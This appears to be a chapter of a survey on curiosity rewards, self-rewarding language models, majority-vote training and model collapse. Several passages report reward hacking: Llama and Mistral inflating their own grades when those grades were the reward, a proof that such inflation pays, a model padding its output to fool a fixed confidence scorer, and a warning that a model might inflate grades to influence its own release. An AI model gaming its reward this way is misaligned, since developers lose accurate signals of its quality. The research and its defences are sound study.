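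Predicting every detail of an image is difficult, and much of the detail has nothing to do with the agent. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a program that learned to infer the agent's action from the views before and after it. The program measured prediction errors only in the features it had learned for this task. A passing cloud doesn't help identify the action, so the program could ignore it. Scherr and colleagues later used the copy of an action in a similar way, to train a network to recognise images.

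The method fails if the agent controls a source of noise. Yuri Burda and colleagues described this "noisy TV" problem in 2018. A television that shows random images remains unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps receiving a reward. If the agent holds the remote control, features that encode the noise may help to identify its action, because noise on the screen shows that the agent pressed the button. Pathak and colleagues' filter would then not filter out the noise.

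In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested this in a task where an agent drives an underpowered car in a valley. They removed the usual rewards and gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. They measured how much of the range of positions and speeds the agent explored, averaged over five runs.

| Source of the curiosity reward | Coverage without the noise action | Coverage with it |
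|---|---|---|
| Error in features related to the agent's action (Pathak and colleagues, 2017) | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several models (Pathak and colleagues, 2019) | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Hou and colleagues' method rewards improvement in prediction rather than prediction error. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, so the agent gets no reward on average for noise it cannot learn to predict.

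The table also shows a drawback, since their agent explored less than the other two when there was no noise. With noise, it explored more than the disagreement method, but this lead is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. In a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit, a rival method did best without noise, reaching 1,276 places. Hou and colleagues' method did best when one wall flickered (1,434) and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340).

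The original curiosity reward fails when outcomes are noisy because it depends on the size of an error, not its direction. If an agent predicts 0.5 for a coin that lands on 0 or 1, it is wrong by 0.5 every time. In the example of random self-grades, positive and negative errors cancelled out, but here every error counts as positive, so the rewards add up.

A second subtraction can correct this. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, subtract an estimate of the error that will remain when the agent has learned all it can:

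reward = current error − estimated error after learning

For the coin, the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For a new switch that reliably turns on a light, it might be 1 − 0 = 1. The critic, a separate network, learns the second term from the errors that remain after each update. It can do this early in training because learning that a coin is unpredictable is easier than learning a complete model of the world. Bhaskara and Wang show that Schmidhuber's original reward is a special case in which the second term is zero.

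Unlike an ordinary baseline, the critic's estimate depends on the action, so subtracting it changes what the agent learns to do. The agent can still explore at the start because the subtraction removes only the error that will remain after training, not the whole expected reward. In a small simulated grid world with both predictable and random events, the agent learned a more accurate model faster than agents that used raw error or visit counts. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works with complex images. If the network is too small to learn something, the critic will also count the resulting error as noise, and the agent will stop exploring it.

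An agent that seeks surprise can be drawn to a random source even when it already knows exactly how random the source is. Viteri and colleagues prove this with an imaginary machine whose alarm may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a display that shows random colours. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off for good. The agent already knows the rule that generates the colours, so it learns nothing from the display, but each colour still brings one bit of surprise, as a fair coin flip does. An agent that maximises surprise will always skip the inspection, however much it discounts later rewards.

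Rewarding learning avoids rewarding this noise, but it isn't always a safe substitute. Viteri and colleagues also show that some rewards for changes in belief can favour a lesson that comes in stages over one that provides more information at once. This resembles the problem with the slow predictor of self-praise, where the agent gains reward while the predictor catches up.

Learning progress can also be hard to measure, because the agent's updated model has to predict an observation again to show how much the agent learned from it. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) considers models that learn from their input sequence without changing their weights. Such a model's errors come from predicting each observation before seeing it, so in general they can't, alone, show how much better the model would predict that observation afterwards.

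Developers have also applied curiosity to language models. *CDE* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned low probability. Without a limit, the model could earn the bonus by writing improbable nonsense, so the method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. If that fraction is a quarter, a correct answer with a reward of 1 can receive a bonus of at most 0.25, and a wrong answer with a reward of 0 receives none. The cap doesn't distinguish between improbable answers that help the model learn and those that are merely odd.

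## What happens when a model's own judgement is its reward?

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) put real language models in much the same situation as the imaginary agent that chose between work and self-praise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence.

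In one condition, the reward was an outside score. For the summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from using the grade as the reward, not from the act of grading.

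Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. When the outside score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Llama's average grade for summaries was about 0.92 higher than the outside score when the grade was the reward, and 0.55 higher when the grade wasn't used in training. For film reviews, the average grade was only about 0.20 higher than the outside score when the grade was the reward, and about the same or lower when it wasn't.

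The figure of 0.55 is hard to interpret as overconfidence. The model never saw the reference summary, and a good summary can use different words, so even a fair grader might give a grade much higher than the ROUGE score. This problem affects both self-grading conditions equally. The remaining difference of 0.37 reflects both higher grades and worse summaries.

The models inflated their grades even though Africa and Ting subtracted a running average of recent rewards before each update. This average is an ordinary baseline, so subtracting it does not remove the incentive to inflate.

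### Why inflating the grade pays

Africa and Ting also prove that an agent in this position does best by inflating. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action that yields 1 is always available, and honest work yields at most r on average, where r is below 1. If γ is the discount factor, an agent that always takes the sure action collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most anyone could collect. An agent that works once and then does the best it can gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The loss from that one round of work is therefore at least

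1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

If work yields 0.6, each round of it costs at least 0.4, however much the agent values the future.

In the experiment, though, the models wrote the answer before the grade, so a model could solve the problem properly and still give itself full marks. Mistral came close to this in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Llama mostly abandoned the task. The proof implies that the quality of the answer stops affecting the reward, but not that the quality has to fall.

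Africa and Ting call the inflation wireheading, which fits the definition because the models directly controlled their reward. But the experimenters had given them that control, so the models did not have to discover how to tamper with their reward. Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models, three tasks and a very simple form of manipulation. Larger models might not inflate their grades, or might exploit them more subtly.

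### Self-rewarding language models

A lenient grader does less harm if training uses its grades only to compare answers with each other. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used grades this way in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with a system built on Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model.

1. They trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had ranked them.
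2. A separate model, which stayed fixed, wrote new requests.
3. The model in training wrote four answers to each request. It graded each answer three times on a five-point scale that covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair. If the grades were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
5. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The resulting model then started again from step 2.

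If the model gave all four answers full marks, they would tie and it would learn nothing from them. Raising every grade by the same amount would not change the pairs either, so general leniency brings no advantage. But a consistent bias toward one kind of answer gives that kind an advantage. For example, if the model grades longer answers higher, they win the pairs and the next model writes longer answers.

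GPT-4 compared each version's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model won 9.94 percent of these comparisons after the first step, 15.38 percent after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44 percent after two. Its grades also agreed more closely with human rankings, although the later rounds included no grading examples. But the method did not help with mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

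The training also relied on judgements from outside the model. People had indirectly set the grading standard, and every 200 training steps Claude 2, another company's model, compared the latest answers with earlier ones so that the researchers could decide when to stop. The experiment ended after two rounds of self-rewarding, so it provides little evidence about whether the gains would have continued.

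Later versions changed how the model judges its answers. In Meta-Rewarding, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, the model also judges its own judgements and learns from the results. Its developers reasoned that a judge that stopped improving would eventually reward the wrong things. They separately tried to counter the preference for long answers. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges each step of a solution instead of the whole, because earlier versions did poorly in mathematics.

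*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory of repeated self-rewarding in which the reward is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. This reward measures the model's confidence, whereas the Llama 2 results came from grades that the model wrote, so the theory does not directly explain them.

### Majority vote as the reward

Mathematical problems usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so an answer that a model reaches often over repeated attempts is more likely to be right. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a reward. The model answered each question 64 times, and each attempt earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it did not.

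The researchers trained the models directly on test questions, without the correct answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent, and that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6 to 10.0 percent. But on a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

More surprisingly, single answers from the trained model were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which had supplied the first labels. On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of those labels were correct, but Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 percent of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned 0.

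That figure overstates how good the reward is. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times, always wrongly, and its most common answer appears 10 times. The other 54 answers correctly earn 0, so the rewards are 84 percent accurate, but every positive reward goes to the same mistake. The model can't learn the right answer to that question from those rewards, so any improvement has to come from other questions.

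*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports evidence that a model trained on its own votes can improve even on questions where the vote is wrong. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own update accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them.

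The updates from correct labels partly point in the same direction, while the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. As the number of questions increases, the shared part of the total update grows in proportion to that number, but the combined error grows only in proportion to its square root. With 400 questions instead of 100, the shared part is four times as large and the combined error only twice as large.

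To test this, Wilson and colleagues deliberately spoiled rewards that were based on the correct answers. They compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from the unspoiled rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

| Reward | Share of wrong rewards | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
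| Correct answers, with some rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct answers, with rewards reversed for the longest right and shortest wrong answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied to more answers | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Systematic errors do far more damage than the same number of random ones. This matters for any model that grades itself, because a bias toward long or confident answers affects its grades on every question.

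Votes and correct answers worked equally well as rewards in single training steps, but not over a whole run. After 20 steps, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2 percent of 500 test problems with votes as the reward and 84.5 percent with correct answers, up from 74.7 percent. The share of single answers that were right rose by similar amounts, 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have given by majority.

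### Confidence as the reward

A model's confidence can serve as a reward without any voting. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. As a model writes, it assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or fragment of one). Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from U, a distribution in which all tokens are equally likely:

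self-certainty = average over the answer of KL(U ‖ p)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If there were only two tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 percent would score 0, 90 and 10 percent would score 0.51, and 99 and 1 percent would score 1.61. The formula doesn't include the correct answer to the question.

Zhao and colleagues used different rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematical problems. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards on two sets of mathematical problems and one set of programming tasks.

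| Reward | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (harder mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding confidence worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which the training had not covered. But some of the gains from such training come from the model using abilities it already has. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K with self-certainty as its reward. Before training, it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. The training stopped this, so the model could use the school mathematics it already knew.

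### How the gains turn into collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran longer experiments in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two sets of problems, the model did about as well at its peak as it did when trained with correct answers. On the harder DAPO set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell steeply, just as the reward rose sharply.

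By then, the model was responding to every question with an almost random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This earned the maximum reward because every attempt agreed with the majority answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically why the most common answer gains a larger share of the votes as training continues. Let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If each round of training reached the best policy for the current votes, it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a starting probability of 40 percent would rise to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. Real training goes only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains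 a similar result.

More attempts per question would not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a vote that is wrong by chance from one that is wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More attempts correct only the chance errors.

He and colleagues checked the hardening on individual problems by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, this time with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only 3 cases, and in the other 22 the model became more confident in the answer it had started with. But when they trained it on six problems it mostly got wrong, it learned to solve two others it had previously failed. That fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that what a model learns from one question can help with another.

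All five self-generated rewards in one comparison eventually made the model worse, in different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 90 percent per token, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35 percent and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.003 percent. The model therefore learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The model deteriorated most slowly when the reward was majority vote or self-certainty.

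*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with self-certainty, which led to collapse in every setting tested. The table shows how soon majority voting failed in several experiments.

| Experiment | Model and questions | When performance failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Decline after 400–600 steps |
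| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, science | Collapse after 500 steps |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Collapse by step 40 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | Collapse by step 200 |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |

The step counts are not directly comparable because the number of questions per step varies. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so their model peaked before it had gone through all the problems once. The most stable run by He and colleagues went through nearly the same set of problems about four times.

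### When such training lasts

The number of training problems strongly affects whether performance stays stable. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's reward rose as its accuracy fell. Repeating the 32- and 512-problem runs with different random seeds gave the same results.

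A likely reason is that a model can memorise an answer for each of 32 questions. Once all its attempts agree, they earn the same reward, so the model has nothing left to learn from. With thousands of new questions, memorising is harder than finding one answer that works for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for why their model did not collapse when trained on the 30 AIME problems.

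He et al. picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on those answers as labels still improved its results on other problems. The gains from such small sets are limited, though, because training effectively stops once the model's answers to each problem match.

What the model learned beforehand matters too. In Rahman and colleagues' longer runs, majority voting helped only models that had already been trained extensively in mathematics. Zuo and colleagues did find an improvement in Llama, but they trained on small test sets, so their result doesn't contradict this. Rahman and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on worked solutions before it began to learn from votes. The later training helped only if the solutions included the full reasoning, and further training on mathematical text increased the benefit.

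They think this worked because the model's reasoning came to support its answers. Llama had often reached correct answers through steps that did not justify them, which suggests it was memorising. He and colleagues also found that a version of Qwen trained on another model's reasoning kept its rewards more than 80 percent accurate throughout, while the ordinary version collapsed.

Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also tended to gain more from training with correct answers. He et al. therefore propose that developers use a short run with majority voting to choose a model for that training. The short run needs no correct answers and used less than a fifth as many tokens as testing each model in full.

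### Defences

Separating the reward from the self-grade removes the direct incentive to inflate the grade. When Africa and Ting did this, the reward followed the outside score again, although the grades for summaries remained high. But training then needs an outside score, which self-grading was supposed to replace. Africa and Ting also warn that a model which understood how people use its grades might inflate them anyway, for example to influence whether its developers release it. Another option is to reward the model for grading accurately, which also requires some outside evidence of the right grade.

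Early stopping needs much less outside information. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used their correct answers to monitor training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on these problems as on the other tests, so a small sample was enough to show when to stop. Early stopping preserves the gains made before the peak but can't add to them.

Shafayat and colleagues also took all the votes from the original model and kept those labels fixed. This prevented the collapse, and the model did about as well as with changing labels. A fixed label works somewhat like the finch's memory of its tutor, since practice doesn't alter the standard. But when Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the model to score confidence, the model they were training learned after about 100 steps to append an extra problem that it had already solved, which raised its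 score while its accuracy fell. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this.

The difference probably comes from whether the labels or the scorer were fixed. If the label for a question is 12, a model can earn the reward only by answering 12. A fixed scorer can score any text, so the model can search for text that gets too high a score. Updating the scorer prevented this, but the later results with self-certainty suggest that it does not make long training safe. Fixed labels have a drawback too, since Wilson and colleagues found that a model learned much less from the original model's labels than from equally accurate labels produced by the current one.

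Training on easier questions delays the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of the problems where its attempts agreed most, and it went through them three times without collapsing. It also did about as well as a model trained on the whole set with correct answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on both the original question and a rephrased version, and voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models where it declined sharply under ordinary voting. But a model that always gave the same answer would still satisfy both votes, so rephrasing seems to make the collapse harder to reach without removing the reward for it.

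Mixing in an outside check can make it unprofitable. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining rewards but did not test it, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Let w be the weight of the vote and 1 − w the weight of a check against the correct answer. A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns w. A model that tries to solve the problems, agrees with its own majority 60 percent of the time and is right 40 percent of the time earns

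0.6 × w + 0.4 × (1 − w)

Honest attempts earn more reward when w is below 0.5. On harder problems, where the model agrees with itself 30 percent of the time and is right 10 percent of the time, w has to be below 0.125. The check therefore needs the most weight on the problems the model is worst at. The same limits apply if the check covers only some questions, provided the model can't tell which ones.

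### Where judging is easier than producing

Self-judgement is most likely to work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 34 from 4, 6 and 7. Finding 4 × 7 + 6 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one multiplication and one addition.

He and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 such puzzles. Each model wrote a solution, then followed a separate instruction to check whether it was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models became more accurate than when rewarded for confidence. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less reliable, as if the model had begun to exploit its own checking, but their reliability then recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising during both phases.

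However, the model had to be competent at checking. A version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions improved from above 60 percent accuracy to above 80 percent with either of two wordings of the checking instruction. The version without that training improved with only one of the wordings.

He and colleagues group this method with external rewards, such as running a program's tests, and argue that such checks stay reliable as a model improves. That is true of a test suite or a proof checker. In the Countdown experiment, however, the model judged its own answers, so it could still have learned to accept wrong sums. It didn't in these runs, perhaps because sums are clearly right or wrong. A few lines of code could also have checked them without error.

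At the other extreme, the model in Africa and Ting's summary task could not compute the outside score even in principle, because it had not seen the reference, and no short calculation separated a good summary from a bad one. The grades rose furthest above the outside score on this task. The tasks on which developers most want a model to judge itself are often like this one, because they can check the others with a program.

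## Does training on its own outputs ruin a model?

When models trained on their own votes collapsed, it was because the reward encouraged them to agree with themselves. But a model can also get worse by training on its own outputs without any reward. If each generation learns to imitate the outputs of the one before, small errors accumulate and the models drift away from the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. It differs from reward hacking, although the two can combine when a model also chooses which of its outputs to learn from.

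The simplest case needs no neural network. Draw ten numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Calculate the mean and variance of those ten numbers, draw ten new numbers from a bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat. The variance of a small sample is on average slightly too low, because the sample's own mean lies closer to its numbers than the true mean does. For samples of n numbers, the shortfall is one part in n each time:

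expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With ten numbers, each round removes a tenth of the variance on average. The table also shows how often a bell curve centred on 0 with that variance would produce a value more than 2 away from 0.

| Round | Expected variance | Share of values beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.07% |
| 20 | 0.12 | about 1 in 100 million |

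Rare values disappear long before the curve shrinks to a point. The mean also drifts, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the previous one. By the time the variance is close to zero, the curve's centre is typically about 1 away from where it began.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shortfall and keeps the expected variance at 1, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. In a typical run with ten numbers, the variance falls to about a tenth after 20 rounds, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average at 1. Larger samples slow the collapse. With 100 numbers and no correction, the expected variance takes 69 rounds to halve. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the collapse is exponential in the number of rounds for several standard distributions.

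The same thing happens to words. If a word makes up 0.1 percent of a text, a random sample of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the word can't recover it.

### The experiment that made the problem known

The problem became widely known through a 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They name three sources of error, the main one being the finite size of each sample, as in the example. A model may also be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, and training may fail to find the best fit the model could represent. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble the original data and usually vary much less.

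Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next generation on this dataset. They continued to generation 9 and ran the experiment five times.

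The experiment measured performance by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered the original model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Models that learned only from generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the real data, and performance fell only slightly. The real data may not account for the whole difference, because that version also made ten passes through the data instead of five.

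Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

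Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which may account for part of the narrowing. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it tends to leave out unusual ones even if the model has learned them perfectly.

The loop also depends on each generation learning from its predecessor's text as if it were information about the world, and nothing in the training data marks that text as model-written. In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's terms, which these researchers do not use, the model treats reafference as exafference. Shumailov and colleagues want developers to share information about where text comes from, but they note that nobody knows how to track machine-written text at scale.

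### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the version with the largest losses, each generation's text replaced all the earlier data. Real developers can keep their earlier data, so in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two methods: replacing the earlier data and adding each generation's outputs to it.

Researchers trained language models with between 9 and 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. This held for every model they tried. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping the first dataset, not from human authorship.

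Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the old data with a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, but more slowly. It declined faster when sampling favoured likely tokens more strongly, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

Linear regression shows why keeping the data matters. Suppose a model estimates how several inputs determine an output, and its estimates then generate new outputs with fresh random noise. If c is the error of the first model, which learned from real data, the expected error of model n is

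with replacement: c × n

with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With replacement, each generation adds its full share of noise. With accumulation, the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the data. It agrees with the previous model except for its noise, so

new estimate = previous estimate + effect of the new noise ÷ n

The error is a squared quantity, so the new noise adds only c/n² to it. However long the process continues, these additions never total more than cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. The table shows the errors when c is 0.1.

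| Generation | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

So accumulation limits the damage, but in this example the synthetic data never help. The error ends up 64 percent higher than if the developers had stopped after the first model. A hundred batches of real data would have reduced it to 0.001.

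The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models called variational autoencoders on 200,000 photographs of faces. The error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they lost details such as glasses. An earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, which used another type of model and a much smaller dataset, had found rapid deterioration even when data accumulated.

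### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error counts as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. Others refer to vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of material that the original data could not have contained.

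Two groups can therefore disagree about whether the same graph shows collapse. One team trained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces. The model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar problem in the 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, where perplexity rose, fell again, and settled between 12.5 and 50 percent above its starting value, so the model got worse but did not keep getting worse.

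How to read two recent claims depends on the definition of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the decline as robust to scale. If collapse means any loss compared with real data, both claims are compatible with an error that stays bounded when data accumulate. Neither is evidence that future models will become useless.

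Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long total collapse would take. If a model only resamples from a list of possible items, the expected number of generations until one item remains is proportional to

number of samples × entropy of the original data

where entropy measures the variety of the data. The stock of public text is around a quadrillion tokens. Taken at face value, this formula would allow trillions of generations before anyone noticed total collapse beginning.

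The formula gives little information about rare material. An item expected to appear once in a sample has about a 37 percent chance of being absent, whether the sample contains a thousand items or a quadrillion. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose rare cases, but they don't know how much will disappear or how quickly. They warn that minority groups may bear much of the harm. Their more optimistic forecast, that overall error will not grow catastrophically, assumes that developers keep their old data and continue to improve their filters.

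### How much outside data is enough?

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, made a stronger claim about closed training in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026). He argued that a model must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. He was challenging the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself with less and less human input. In his view, such a system would lose the outside information that keeps it accurate. Hackaday presented the argument to a wider audience in *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*.

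A later version of the paper narrows the claim. Suppose that a share α (alpha) of each round's training data comes from the real distribution and the rest from the current model. If the model learns this mixture perfectly, then

remaining gap = original gap × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

The outside share can fall towards zero and the model will still approach the real distribution, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the original gap remains after 99 rounds. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on fall too fast, and half the gap never closes. With finite samples, the model will also approach the real distribution if the number of outside examples in each round keeps growing.

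Zenil's more lasting point is that imitating its own outputs does not by itself improve a model. Perfect imitation leaves the model unchanged, and imperfect imitation introduces errors. Improvement requires something that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the result of an experiment. Zenil counts these as outside information even if a model wrote all the training data. He thinks the hard case is a system that must also improve its own means of evaluation, since its evaluations could agree with its outputs when both are wrong.

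Whether a model collapses depends on whether its training information is anchored in a stable source, which need not be a person. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar result for networks of models that learn from each other. A model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing if the other model draws only on stable sources. It collapses if errors from an unstable source can reach it, even through several other models.

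### Filtering by a verifier

So far, each generation has learned from its predecessor's unfiltered outputs, but developers often keep only the best ones. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps by training a network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. This task suits the test because a computer can check every answer exactly.

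After training on 200,000 examples, the network got 20.2 percent of new problems right to within 1 percent. When it generated 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60.4 percent of problems. But the candidate it gave the highest probability was right for only 19.2 percent, so its probabilities were not a reliable way to pick out right answers.

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on the first network's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a network worse than the first. When an exact check removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

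A filter need not be perfect. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability p. If the filter keeps a share φ (phi) of the right answers and a share ψ (psi) of the wrong ones, most of the remaining answers are right when

(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

which means that p must be below φ / (φ + ψ). A filter that keeps every right answer and half the wrong ones can cope with an error rate of up to two thirds. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier switches at this threshold from always right to always wrong.

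The eigenvalue network did better than this theory suggests. It was wrong about 80 percent of the time, so by the formula, training would be worthwhile only if a filter let through at most a quarter of its wrong answers. In the experiment, training became worthwhile when the filter let through about half. This is probably because errors on a yes-or-no question are all in the same direction, while wrong eigenvalues are scattered and partly cancel out, as wrong votes did in Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

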